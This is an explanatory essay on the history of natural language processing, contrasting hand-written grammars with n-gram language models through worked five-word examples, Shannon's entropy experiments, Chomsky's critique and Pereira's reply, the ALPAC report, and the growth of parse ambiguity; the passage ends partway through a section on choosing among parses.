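# How statistical language models displaced hand-built grammars, and what neural language models inherited

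## How a grammar and a word-frequency model treat the same sentences

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that gets computers to handle human language in tasks such as transcribing speech, translating, answering questions and correcting spelling. Through the 1970s and 1980s, most people in the field used hand-built grammars. A linguist or programmer wrote rules defining which strings of words are English sentences and what structure each one has, and a program applied the rules to whatever a user typed. Around 1990 researchers began to replace these grammars with statistical models, which rely on word counts from large bodies of text. Since about 2013 they have turned to neural networks, which learn from far more text. Manning, in *History of Natural Language Processing*, a Stanford lecture, dates the hand-built period to 1970–1992 and the statistical period to 1993–2012.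 Those dates fit work on written text, but speech researchers had been counting words since the 1970s.

Five English words, *the*, *dog*, *cat*, *sees* and *sleeps*, are enough to show how a grammar and a model built from counts do different jobs.

### A grammar for five words

A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A noun phrase is *the* plus a noun. The verb *sees* needs an object, and the verb *sleeps* takes none. Linguists write such rules with arrows, where the arrow means "can consist of" and the upright bar means "or":

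```
Sentence          →  NounPhrase VerbPhrase
NounPhrase        →  the Noun
VerbPhrase        →  TransitiveVerb NounPhrase
VerbPhrase        →  IntransitiveVerb
Noun              →  dog | cat
TransitiveVerb    →  sees
IntransitiveVerb  →  sleeps
```

Rules of this form make up a context-free grammar, so named because each rule rewrites one category whatever stands to the left or right of it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, trace the formal definition to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1956. It has four parts: a set of words, a set of categories, a set of rules, and one category to start from. A string of words belongs to the language if some series of rewrites leads to it from the starting category. For *the dog sees the cat* the series takes seven steps. Sentence becomes NounPhrase VerbPhrase; the noun phrase becomes *the* Noun and then *the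 dog*; the verb phrase becomes TransitiveVerb NounPhrase; the verb becomes *sees*; and two more steps turn the last noun phrase into *the cat*. A tree records the same steps:

```
                  Sentence
          ┌──────────┴───────────┐
     NounPhrase             VerbPhrase
      ┌───┴───┐           ┌──────┴───────┐
     the    Noun   TransitiveVerb   NounPhrase
              │           │          ┌───┴───┐
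             dog         sees       the    Noun


│


cat
```

This tree is the parse of the sentence, the structure the grammar assigns to it. The verb *sees* and its object, *the cat*, form a verb phrase, and the subject, *the dog*, is outside it.

The rules produce exactly six sentences: either animal sleeps, or either animal sees either animal. All six are grammatical, meaning that they follow the rules of the language, whatever they mean and however often they occur. *The cat sees the cat* is an odd thing to report, but it is as grammatical as the other five.

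*The dog sees the dog sees the cat* has no parse under these rules, so they make it ungrammatical. The sentence is complete after *the dog sees the dog*, and no rule has a place for the remaining *sees the cat*. A patient reader of English might make sense of the string by supplying *that* after the first *sees*. Adding a rule that a verb phrase can be a transitive verb plus a whole sentence would allow this reading, but somebody has to notice the gap and write the rule, and grammar writers spend much of their time doing this.

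### The same five words as counts

A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. Jelinek, who led the IBM group that gave the term its modern sense, defined it in nearly those words. The simplest kind is the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. A bigram model uses one preceding word and a trigram model two. The window has to be short because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *N-gram Language Models*, even the whole web is too small to give reliable counts of entire sentences, since people keep making up new ones.

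Estimating a bigram model requires a corpus, a collection of machine-readable text. For example, a corpus might contain three sentences: *the dog sees the cat*, *the cat sees the dog*, and *the dog sleeps*. We put a marker START before each sentence and END after it, then count how often each word follows each other word.

| Previous word | the | dog | cat | sees | sleeps | END | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
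| START | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| sees | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| sleeps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of a word given the word before it is the count of the pair divided by the total for its row. *The* occurs five times and *dog* follows it three times, so the probability of *dog* after *the* is 3/5. The probability of a sentence is the product of these fractions from START to END. The END marker is also needed because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, without it the probabilities would add up to one separately for each sentence length, and the model would give no single distribution over all sentences.

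For *the dog sees the cat* the six factors are

```
START→the   the→dog   dog→sees   sees→the   the→cat   cat→END
    1     ×   3/5   ×    1/3   ×     1    ×   2/5   ×   1/2    =  1/25
```

*The dog sees the dog sees the cat* goes through the same steps but repeats *dog sees the* before *cat*. The repetition adds the factors 3/5, 1/3 and 1, which multiply to 1/5, so the sentence's probability is 1/125. A second repetition would lower it to 1/625. The probability keeps shrinking with each repetition but never reaches zero, because every pair of neighbouring words is ordinary.

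*The cat sleeps*, by contrast, has a probability of 0. The corpus contains *cat* twice, followed once by *sees* and once by END, but never by *sleeps*, so the product is 1 × 2/5 × 0 × 1 = 0. A single missing pair makes the probability of the whole sentence 0, however common its other pairs are.

| String | Toy grammar | Bigram probability |
|---|---|---|
| the dog sleeps | grammatical | 1/5 |
| the dog | ungrammatical | 1/5 |
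| the dog sees the cat | grammatical | 1/25 |
| the cat sees the dog | grammatical | 1/25 |
| the dog sees the dog sees the cat | ungrammatical | 1/125 |
| the cat sleeps | grammatical | 0 |

The model gives the fragment *the dog* as high a probability as any full sentence, because one of the three occurrences of *dog* ends a sentence. The six sentences that the grammar allows have a total probability of 9/25. The other 16/25, nearly two thirds, goes to strings that break the rules.

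Engineers avoid zero probabilities by smoothing, which moves a little probability from word pairs that occur in the corpus to pairs that do not. Smoothing gives a nonzero probability to the grammatical *the cat sleeps*, but also to the ungrammatical *cat the sees*.

Using a longer window doesn't immediately rule out the repeated *sees*. A trigram model estimated from the same three sentences gives the eight-word string a probability of 1/108, slightly more than before. A model of four-word sequences gives it zero, but also gives zero to everything else except the three sentences of the corpus, which get 1/3 each, so the model only reproduces the text it was estimated from. The same thing happens at a realistic scale. When Jurafsky and Martin drew random sentences from n-gram models of Shakespeare's works, about 885,000 words, the trigram output sounded Shakespearean, while the four-word model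 produced *It cannot be but so*, a line from *King John*.

### Goal, output and cost

A grammar is meant to separate the grammatical sequences of a language from the ungrammatical ones. Sampson (1992), in *Probabilistic Parsing*, notes that Chomsky's first book made this the fundamental aim of analysing a language. A model built from counts instead estimates how likely a string is to appear in text like the corpus. That likelihood depends on grammar, but also on what people talk about. Jurafsky and Martin show this with queries to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. In those queries, the word after *want* is *to* two times in three, and *Chinese* follows *want* about six times as often as *English* does. The bigram table records both patterns in the same form, although the first reflects the grammar of an English verb and the second reflects which food people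 asked about.

Hu and co-authors describe the mismatch in terms of zeros. According to Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, some linguistic theories would have an ideal grammar give every ungrammatical string a probability of zero, while language models by their nature give every string something. They count this in the models' favour, since any system in real use has to cope with ungrammatical input. (The raw toy model above is full of zeros, but they fall on good and bad strings alike.)

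Researchers disagreed about whether to draw a line between grammatical and ungrammatical strings at all. Sampson offered the example *Best before see base of can*, which he was sure everyone would have called impossible ten or fifteen years earlier, and which had since become one of the most common sentences in written British English. His own parser looked for the tree that most resembled those in a database of analysed sentences, without checking whether it was legal. Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues (2005), in *Beauty and the Beast*, defend the line on practical grounds. They worked with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built grammar that parses well-formed strings and is meant to fail on the rest. This strictness leaves fewer spurious parses to choose from, and it keeps a program that writes sentences from writing ungrammatical ones. These advantages help little when a program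 has to handle whatever customers type.

A grammar returns one parse, several, or none, while the bigram model returns a number. The model gives both *the dog sees the cat* and *the cat sees the dog* a probability of 1/25, which doesn't show which animal does the seeing, as the parses do. But a speech recogniser choosing between *I will be back soonish* and *I will be bassoon dish*, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, needs a number and can do without a parse. Parses don't settle everything about meaning either. Groucho Marx's *I shot an elephant in my pajamas* has two, one with the hunter in the pajamas and one with the elephant in them, and an ordinary set of rules supplies both with no reason to prefer either. Brown, Jelinek and colleagues (1992) note in *Acquisition of language models from text* that a language model containing a grammar can assign probabilities to the parses as well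 as to the string.

The test of a grammar is whether it finds the correct parse for sentences its author never saw, and its coverage is the share of real sentences for which it does. People also use "coverage" more loosely for the share of sentences that get at least one parse, but Carroll, Briscoe and Sanfilippo point out in *Parser Evaluation* that a one-rule grammar that accepts any string of words would then score perfectly. Baldwin and colleagues ran the English Resource Grammar over 20,000 strings from the British National Corpus, and its dictionary had all the words for only 32 percent of them. The grammar parsed 57 percent of that group, and 83 percent of the parsed strings got the correct parse. Strict coverage was therefore 47 percent for strings with familiar words and about 15 percent for the whole sample. Its developers had built the grammar for conversations about meetings and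 for e-commerce email, and it usually parsed more than 80 percent of text of those kinds.

Raising such figures takes a linguist's time. Baldwin and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and attributed 41 percent of the causes to missing dictionary entries and 39 percent to missing constructions. One sentence of advice on exercise failed for four reasons. One was that the grammar had no entry for *exercise* as a verb without an object, which is what the toy grammar records about *sleeps*. Flickinger (2024), in *Implementing a theory at scale*, describes the same grammar, whose range was still expanding thirty years after work on it began. More staff may not speed this up much. Marcus (1994), in *New Trends in Natural Language Processing*, observed that almost every large grammar in existence was the work of a single developer over a long period, and suspected that the parts of a grammar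 interact too much for a team to divide them up.

Building the bigram table took only counting and no linguistics, but filling it takes far more text. Shakespeare's vocabulary of about 29,000 words allows some 844 million different pairs, so even his complete works leave nearly every cell of the table at zero. Filling more cells requires more text and computers that can store the counts. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced counts from just over a trillion words of public web pages, with 1.2 billion different five-word sequences that occur at least 40 times each. Each new kind of text also requires new counts. Jurafsky and Martin found almost no overlap between sentences drawn from models of Shakespeare and of the *Wall Street Journal*, and call such models pretty useless when the corpus and the task differ that much.

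On five words the grammar is clearly the better account of English. It accepts *the cat sleeps*, which the counts miss, and it excludes strings to which the counts assign most of their probability. Chomsky had argued as early as the 1950s that word statistics could not do a grammar's job. The question is why researchers still replaced hand-built grammars with counts, first in speech recognition and then in tagging, translation and parsing. The answer also matters for neural language models, because they too predict the next word and output a probability. That probability may not show what they have learned about grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), small classifiers given a neural model's internal states separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did.

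## 1948–1969: Word statistics and Chomsky's case against them

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, was composing English text by hand from word statistics. He wanted to know how efficiently messages could be sent. Morse code already saved telegraph operators time by giving E, the most common letter, the shortest symbol, a single dot. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon worked out the limit of such savings for any source of messages. He left out meaning because it was irrelevant to the engineering problem, and treated English as a source that emits symbols one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it.

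### Shannon's approximations to English

Shannon produced a series of samples, each using a little more of the statistics of English.

| What determines each choice | Start of the sample, or part of it |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 26 letters and the space, all equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| The letter before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
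| The two letters before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| The word before | ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER THAT THE CHARACTER OF THIS POINT IS |

The last row is the output of a bigram model, which Shannon made without counting anything. He opened a book at random, picked a word and wrote it down. Then he turned to another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it, which became the next word to look for. This gives roughly the right probabilities, because a word that follows *the* one time in fifty will also follow it in about one in fifty of these searches. A trigram sample would have required finding two particular words side by side, and Shannon stopped at bigrams because the labour would have been enormous.

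Shannon noticed that each sample had reasonably good structure over about twice the range used to construct it. In the bigram text, runs of four or more words fit easily into ordinary sentences. He thought the ten-word run "attack on an English writer that the character of this" was "not at all unreasonable", though the full 35-word sample is not a sentence.

Shannon measured this regularity with entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the possible next symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

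```
H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)
```

With 27 equally likely symbols this comes to 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers it to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter to 3.32, and knowing the previous two to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he turned to people, who implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language.

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) reported experiments in which a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. In one passage, which began *The room was not very light*, the subject guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly on the first try and missed mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more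 than five.

These numbers contain as much information as the passage itself. An identical twin who always made the same guesses as the subject could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone, by guessing at each point as many times as the number indicates. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list has a low entropy, and Shannon used the frequencies of the numbers to derive an upper and a lower bound on the entropy of English. When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon settled on about one bit, which makes roughly three quarters of ordinary English redundant. He acknowledged considerable sampling error, but his estimate is still far below 3.1 bits, so much of what makes English predictable must lie more than two letters back.

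### If, either, or, then

To an engineer, these figures suggested that a longer window would bring a model steadily closer to English. Noam Chomsky, a young linguist at MIT, denied that the series was approaching a grammar. He gave two separate reasons in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) and repeated them in his book *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which reached many more linguists. According to Lightfoot's introduction to the second edition, the book grew out of notes for undergraduate classes, and Chomsky took up word-by-word models because the students needed an introduction to devices that generate strings.

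One of his reasons concerns memory. A finite-state device has a fixed number of internal states. It starts in one of them, produces a word each time it moves to another, and has no record of the past except the state it is in. An n-gram model is a device of this kind whose state is the last n−1 words. English has pairs of words that require each other, such as *if* and *then* or *either* and *or*, and whole sentences can stand between the two members of a pair:

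```
If either the dog sleeps or the cat sleeps, then the dog sees the cat.
│  └─────────────────────┘                  │
└───────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

After *if either*, the device still has to produce an *or* and later a *then*. After *either if*, it has to produce them in the opposite order. The two openings must leave it in different states, because otherwise it would allow the same endings after both, and some of its sentences would pair *either* with *then*. Two pairs can open in four ways and m pairs in 2ᵐ ways, so a device that handles m open pairs needs at least 2ᵐ states. Ten open pairs require 1,024. The rules of English set no limit on m, so no finite number of states is enough.

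A context-free grammar has no such trouble. Two more rules in the five-word grammar would do it:

```
Sentence  →  if Sentence then Sentence
Sentence  →  either Sentence or Sentence
```

Each rule produces both members of the pair in one step, and either rule can apply again inside the other. Chomsky then argued that rules of this form were also inadequate for English, and he added transformations, which turn simple sentences into more complex ones.

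The proof is correct, and it covers every finite-state device, including those more powerful than n-gram models. Finite-state devices can handle some dependencies of any length. Chomsky drew one with three states that matches the first symbol of a string to the last across a gap of any length. Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, gives the linguistic equivalent, a finite-state grammar that makes subject and verb agree in number however many words come between them. An n-gram model cannot do this once the gap is too long for its window. In *if the dog sees the cat then*, for example, six words precede *then*, so an n-gram model needs sequences of at least seven words to connect it to *if*.

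How much real English depends on deep nesting is a separate question. Chomsky expected the objection that actual sentences have a limited length. He conceded that a limit would make a finite-state grammar possible, since even a list of sentences is one, but said it would be too complex to be useful. Some arithmetic supports him. With two kinds of pair and at most three pairs open at once, a finite-state grammar must distinguish 15 situations (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and needs a separate copy of its simple-clause rules for each. The context-free grammar needs one copy and its two extra rules.

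But people may use no more than three levels of such nesting. Church, who helped bring statistical methods back around 1990, notes that more than two or three levels are hard to find in corpora. *The cat the dog the man owns sees sleeps* follows the rules of English (the man owns the dog, the dog sees the cat, and the cat sleeps), but hardly anyone accepts it at first sight. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, cite this type of sentence as a well-known case in which grammaticality differs from acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence sounds to speakers. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limits on people's performance, not to their knowledge of the language. Kornai, in *The counterrevolutionary*, a polemic from around Chomsky's ninetieth birthday, replies that Chomsky stretched this distinction to protect his proof.

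Engineers could mostly ignore the dispute. In Church's experience, attempts to capture rare long-distance dependencies fixed a few fringe cases but broke more. The proof also rules out only models with a fixed number of states, with or without probabilities, and leaves open a grammar with nested rules in which every rule has a probability. In *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* (1996), Abney told fellow linguists that much of what computational linguists mean by statistical methods is the study of such grammars.

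### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky's other argument was about frequency itself. He granted that n-gram output looks more and more like English as n grows, but only because longer and longer stretches come straight out of the corpus, as happened with the line from *King John*. In his view there was "no general relation between the frequency of a string" and its grammaticality, and he offered two strings to show it:

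- *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*
- *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*

Chomsky wrote that it was fair to assume no two neighbouring words of "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" had ever occurred together. The reversed string, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", was just as unfamiliar. Yet English speakers read the first with the normal intonation of a sentence and the second with a falling tone on every word, as they would read a list. He concluded that no n-gram model, whatever its n, could tell the two apart. *Syntactic Structures* (1957) extends the claim to "any statistical model for grammaticalness", which would have to rule out both strings "on identical grounds".

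Taken literally, his assumption about the word pairs was wrong. Kornai searched Google Books and found *colorless green* in a mining journal of 1887, *ideas sleep* in a book of 1868, and *sleep furiously* in a 1932 volume about men tired from a day in the ditches. This barely weakens the argument, since Chomsky could have picked rarer words. The more serious error is the step from "never seen" to "equally improbable". Pereira's *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000) credits Abney with identifying this step and points out that it assumes a probabilistic model must give unseen events a probability of zero. That is true if the probabilities are raw relative frequencies, like those in the five-word bigram table, but not if they are smoothed. In 1953, three years before Chomsky's paper, the statistician I. J. Good had published a method, partly due to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability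 of things absent from a sample.

Smoothing alone would not have answered Chomsky's objection, however. If a model scores an unseen pair only by how common its second word is, the two strings get almost equal scores because they contain the same five words. Chomsky's conclusion then still holds, though for a different reason. To tell the strings apart, the model also needs a basis for preferring one unseen pair to another.

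Pereira found it in word classes. His model doesn't go directly from one word to the next. It goes from the first word to one of 16 classes, and from the class to the second word:

```
P(second word | first word)  =  sum over 16 classes of
                                P(class | first word) × P(second word | class)
```

The classes are hidden variables, not specified in advance. A training procedure adjusts the probabilities step by step so that the model fits the corpus better. Suppose, with invented figures, that *green* leads to a certain class nine times in ten, and that this class produces *ideas* once in a thousand words. The probability of *ideas* after *green* is then at least 0.0009, even if the pair never occurs in the corpus, because other words like *green* have come before other words like *ideas*. The model would also need far fewer probabilities than a full bigram table,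 under a million instead of 844 million for Shakespeare's vocabulary.

Pereira trained this model on newspaper text, and it made *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order. The model contains no rules, and nobody labelled words as nouns or verbs. Kornai thinks Chomsky had come very close to the idea, since he knew that adjectives often precede nouns in English and nouns often precede verbs. Kornai also accuses Chomsky of running a disinformation campaign against information theory, but the point about word classes does not depend on that accusation.

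### Ranking two strings and ranking 120

Pereira's result refutes the claim that no statistical model can separate the two strings, but one pair of strings is weak evidence on the much larger question of whether probability can stand in for grammaticality. Sprouse and colleagues estimated trigram models from the British National Corpus, about 100 million words, and these also gave Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than its reversal, by a factor of about 38. The margin is far smaller than Pereira's, partly because a trigram model falls back on pairs and then on single words when a triple is missing from the corpus, and the single words are the same in both strings.

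Then they took all 120 possible orders of the five words. People recruited online saw two orders at a time and chose the more acceptable one. Each of the 7,140 pairs received four judgments, and the researchers used these to rank the orders with the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. Three orders, including *green colorless ideas sleep furiously*, ranked above Chomsky's original. When the researchers compared the original with every other order, the trigram models got 35 percent of the comparisons wrong, while random guessing would get about half wrong. The models got 23 percent wrong on 137 contrasts from a linguistics journal, each between a good and a bad version of a sentence.

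Another of Chomsky's predictions fits these figures better than his claim about the famous pair. He wrote that if all strings of a given length were ranked by how well they match the statistics of English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would appear throughout the list. This is roughly true for trigrams. The models do better than chance, but no cutoff in the list separates the grammatical strings from the ungrammatical ones. Sprouse and colleagues attribute this to a problem Chomsky had pointed out. People seldom write either nonsense or ungrammatical strings, so a low count is not enough to tell which of the two a string is. A recurrent neural network, a later kind of model, had a lower error rate on the 120 orders, 12 percent.

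Some of Chomsky's other objections did not depend on unseen strings having zero probability, so better estimates do not answer them. Manning (2003), who agrees that Chomsky was wrong about unseen strings, lists two in *Probabilistic syntax*. The first is that *New York* is more frequent than *Dayton, Ohio* for reasons unrelated to language. The second is that counts describe the text people produce, whereas Chomsky wanted to describe the knowledge in their heads. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig attributes a related view to Chomsky, that people do not choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the first two in a table, so a model that does may imitate the results and still be wrong about how people speak.

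Abney replied that a grammar without probabilities also disagrees with speakers. *The a are of I* sounds like nonsense to them, but ordinary grammar rules accept it. An *are* is a unit of area, a hundredth of a hectare, so the phrase could name a one-are plot labeled *a* within a larger plot labeled *I*. The rules also find a second parse for *John saw Mary*, as a name for a Mary who has something to do with a kind of saw called a John saw. Rules strict enough to exclude such parses also exclude good sentences that people have actually written. Abney's remedy still uses the grammar to define the possible structures, but it gives each piece of structure a weight and predicts that people will perceive the parse with the greatest total weight.

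### ALPAC and Pierce's letter

None of these replies was published in time to matter. Church lists Chomsky's criticism of n-grams among the events that made interest in statistical methods fade in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Pereira thinks the break was as much personal and ideological as scientific. Zellig Harris, with whom Chomsky had discussed his research at length, had worked out a theory that combined grammatical structure with word statistics. In this theory, certain words require certain classes of other words, and each combination within those classes has its own roughly stable likelihood.

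Funding ran short for other reasons, and John Pierce was behind two of the setbacks. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Labs, where he had supervised the team that invented the transistor. According to Church, he spoke well of both Shannon and Chomsky. He objected to research that promised something close to human intelligence, in which he included machine translation and speech recognition.

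In 1966 Pierce chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, which reviewed machine translation for the American agencies that were funding it. The committee was sceptical about the results. Three decades later the historian John Hutchins, whom Church quotes, still agreed with its main point, that the quality was undoubtedly poor and did not appear to justify the level of support. The committee's report is best known for the collapse in funding that followed, especially in the United States, but it recommended funding both long-term research in linguistics and computational linguistics, which other scientists should judge on its merits, and practical work to improve translation, which should be tested for speed, cost and quality. It also observed that more linguists than ever were trying to test subtler theories against richer data, though they still lacked good,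 easily used methods for handling language on a computer.

Three years later Pierce published a two-page letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, in the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He complained that nobody could tell how well speech recognisers worked. Researchers reported figures such as 95 percent correct, but these held under particular conditions, and performance fell drastically when those changed. He also saw no economically sound use for machines of that quality. Church considers this objection hard to answer even decades later, and points out that a 1993 defence of the field still admitted much higher error rates in the real world than in the laboratory.

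Pierce also objected to the recognisers' method, which was to match patterns in sound without understanding speech. He called this artful deception and compared it to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a doctor in conversation well enough to convince many of its users. He wrote that such deception was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science". According to Church, the letter discouraged funding for speech recognition, as the ALPAC report had for translation.

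## 1970–1987: Grammars written by hand and their cost

After ALPAC, much of the research on language turned to programs that answered typed questions on one subject, such as a company's accounts. Such a program had to find the structure of a question before it could look anything up, so it needed a grammar, and context-free rules made that grammar tedious to write. If the plurals *dogs* and *cats* and the verb forms *see* and *sleep* are added to the five-word grammar, it accepts *the dog sleep*, because its first rule lets any noun phrase stand before any verb phrase. In lecture slides for undergraduates, Tsvetkov (2022) notes that plain noun-phrase and verb-phrase categories are too coarse to enforce agreement in number.

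A grammar writer can split every category into a singular and a plural one, which roughly doubles the number of rules. Adding first, second and third person makes six versions of each. The grammar formalisms of the 1970s and 1980s were largely ways to avoid writing these copies.

### Agreement in one rule

In 1970 William Woods, who later led language research at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), published the augmented transition network. The grammar writer draws a small network for each kind of phrase, and a program works through a sentence by following arrows from state to state. Some arrows consume a word. Others send the program into another network, such as the one for noun phrases, and it returns to the same point when that phrase is complete. A network can call itself in this way, so Chomsky's proof about finite-state devices doesn't apply. "Augmented" refers to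 registers, named slots where the program stores facts as it reads. It can store "singular" after reading *the dog* and check the slot when it reaches the verb. Woods and his colleagues used such a grammar in LUNAR, a program that answered geologists' questions about the rocks from the Apollo missions.

In a definite clause grammar, which Fernando Pereira and David Warren described in 1980, variables inside the rules do the work of the registers. (This is the Pereira whose word classes later separated Chomsky's two strings.) The grammar is itself a program in Prolog, a language for logical deduction, and finding a parse amounts to proving that the string is a sentence. In the arrow notation, such rules look like this:

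```
Sentence          →  NounPhrase[N] VerbPhrase[N]
NounPhrase[N]     →  the Noun[N]
NounPhrase[N]     →  the Noun[N] PrepPhrase
PrepPhrase        →  Preposition NounPhrase[M]
VerbPhrase[N]     →  IntransitiveVerb[N]
```

N and M each stand for singular or plural, and a letter must keep the same value throughout a rule. The dictionary lists *dog* and *sleeps* as singular, *cats* and *sleep* as plural. In *the dog near the cats sleeps*, the noun *dog* makes the whole subject singular. *Cats* makes M plural, but M occurs only in the rule for the prepositional phrase, so it doesn't affect the verb. The first rule therefore requires *sleeps*. It also requires *sleeps* in *the dog near the cats behind the dogs sleeps*, and in any longer version, because it compares two phrases, whatever their length.

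A trigram model predicts the verb only from the two words before it, *the cats*. In ordinary text, *sleep* is far more likely than *sleeps* after these words, so the model would assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence. A longer window fixes this case, but the same error returns when the subject is long enough.

Linguists built theories on features like N. In lexical-functional grammar, which Ronald Kaplan and Joan Bresnan presented in 1982, a sentence has both a tree and a table of its subject, object, tense and so on. The noun and the verb each contribute a value for the subject's number, and the sentence is ungrammatical if the two values clash. Generalized phrase structure grammar, or GPSG, keeps everything in the tree. Gazdar, Klein, Pullum and Sag, who gave the full account in 1985, showed how much a grammar could describe with no more power than context-free rules,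 which Chomsky had called inadequate for English.

GPSG also separates what a phrase contains from the order of its parts. *Generating a grammar for statistical training*, by Sharman, Jelinek and Mercer, describes one set of rules that specifies, for example, that a verb phrase can contain a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, and a second set that specifies which kinds of item come before others. Three parts can be ordered in six ways, so a language that allowed all six would need six context-free rules but only one such GPSG rule. The scheme assumes that the ordering rules are the same in every kind of phrase, which Sharman and colleagues considered contentious.

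### Grammars away from their examples

These notations let each rule cover more, but English still needed a great many rules. Builders usually started from a small set of model sentences, which Marcus says numbered fewer than several hundred for many systems. The systems worked well enough when people typed questions and could rephrase the ones that failed, which Marcus credits to users' "almost magical ability" to adapt to a program's limits. Systems that processed newspaper text could not rely on this, because the sentences were already written.

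In 1990 researchers held an informal test on sentences from the Associated Press newswire, none longer than 13 words. Sharman and colleagues give 23 words as the average for that newswire, so the test sentences were easy. The test included some of the best parsers in the United States, all designed for naturally occurring text. Most of them failed to give the one correct parse for more than 60 percent of the sentences. In 1992 the developer of another well-known system tried it on the same material, and it failed on 70 percent.

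Marcus traces these failures to two causes. Often the grammar did not produce the correct parse, because English has more constructions than anybody had written rules for. The grammar also often produced a huge number of parses, and the program had no good way to pick one.

### Prepositional phrases and Catalan numbers

Features don't help much with the second cause. *Put the block in the box on the table* has two parses. Either the block goes into a box that is on the table, or the block that is in the box goes onto the table. Whether *in the box* belongs with *put* or with *block* has nothing to do with number or person. Adding *in the kitchen* raises the number of parses to five. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, worked out how fast the number grows as more phrases are added.

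| Words that say which block | Where the block should go |
|---|---|
| none | into the box; the box is on the table, and the table is in the kitchen |
| none | into the box; the box is on the table, and the box is in the kitchen |
| in the box | onto the table, which is in the kitchen |
| in the box, which is on the table | into the kitchen |
| in the box, and itself on the table | into the kitchen |

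The first two rows describe the same kitchen, and a person would hardly notice the difference, but they are separate trees and a parser has to build both.

A fourth phrase brings the number to 14. The general rule comes from lining up the block and its n phrases as n + 1 items and joining neighbours two at a time until everything is in one tree. The last join splits the row into a left part and a right part, each of which has its own number of trees. Multiplying the two numbers and adding up the results over every possible split gives the total:

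```
C(n) = C(0)×C(n−1) + C(1)×C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)×C(0),   with C(0) = 1

C(4) =    1×5      +    1×2      +  2×1  +  5×1        = 14
```

These are the Catalan numbers, long familiar to mathematicians. There is also a direct formula, C(n) = (2n)! / (n! (n+1)!).

| Prepositional phrases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 132 | 429 | 1,430 | 4,862 |

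Church and Patil checked the prediction with their parser, EQSP, on sentences of the form *It was the number of products of products of products*. The parser returned the Catalan number each time, up to nine phrases, which gave 4,862 parses. Each further phrase multiplies the count by a little less than four, so twenty phrases would give about 6.6 billion parses. The count grows in the same way for strings of nouns and for phrases joined with *and*.

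Words that can be two parts of speech add more parses. One of their examples contains the words *to total with products near profits*. If *total* is a noun, *to total* is the first of three prepositional phrases, and there are 5 parses. If *total* is a verb, there are only two prepositional phrases and 2 parses. The example therefore has 5 + 2 = 7 parses, and one more prepositional phrase would raise the number to 14 + 5 = 19.

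Ordinary questions were nearly as ambiguous as contrived phrases like "products of products of products." Church and Patil ran EQSP on about 500 sentences from an experiment in which business people typed questions to what they thought was a computer, but a person in another room answered. Almost 2 percent of the sentences had 300 parses or more. The most ambiguous had 958. It was a request that began "In as much as allocating costs is a tough job" and went on to ask for the total costs of each product.

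Church and Patil proposed that a program could count the phrases and look up the ready-made set of trees in a table, instead of building such trees one at a time. This would take time proportional to the length of the sentence, while their parser took time proportional to the cube of the length. But the method still leaves 958 parses to choose from.

### "Look at a lot of sentences"

To choose among parses, grammar builders wrote down more knowledge. Magerman's *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994) lists restrictions on which meanings can combine, logical conditions, and hand-set weights that add up to a score for each parse. He illustrates the need for them with two commands, *Print the file in the buffer* and *Print the file on the printer*. *In the buffer* modifies *file*, while *on the printer* modifies *print*.

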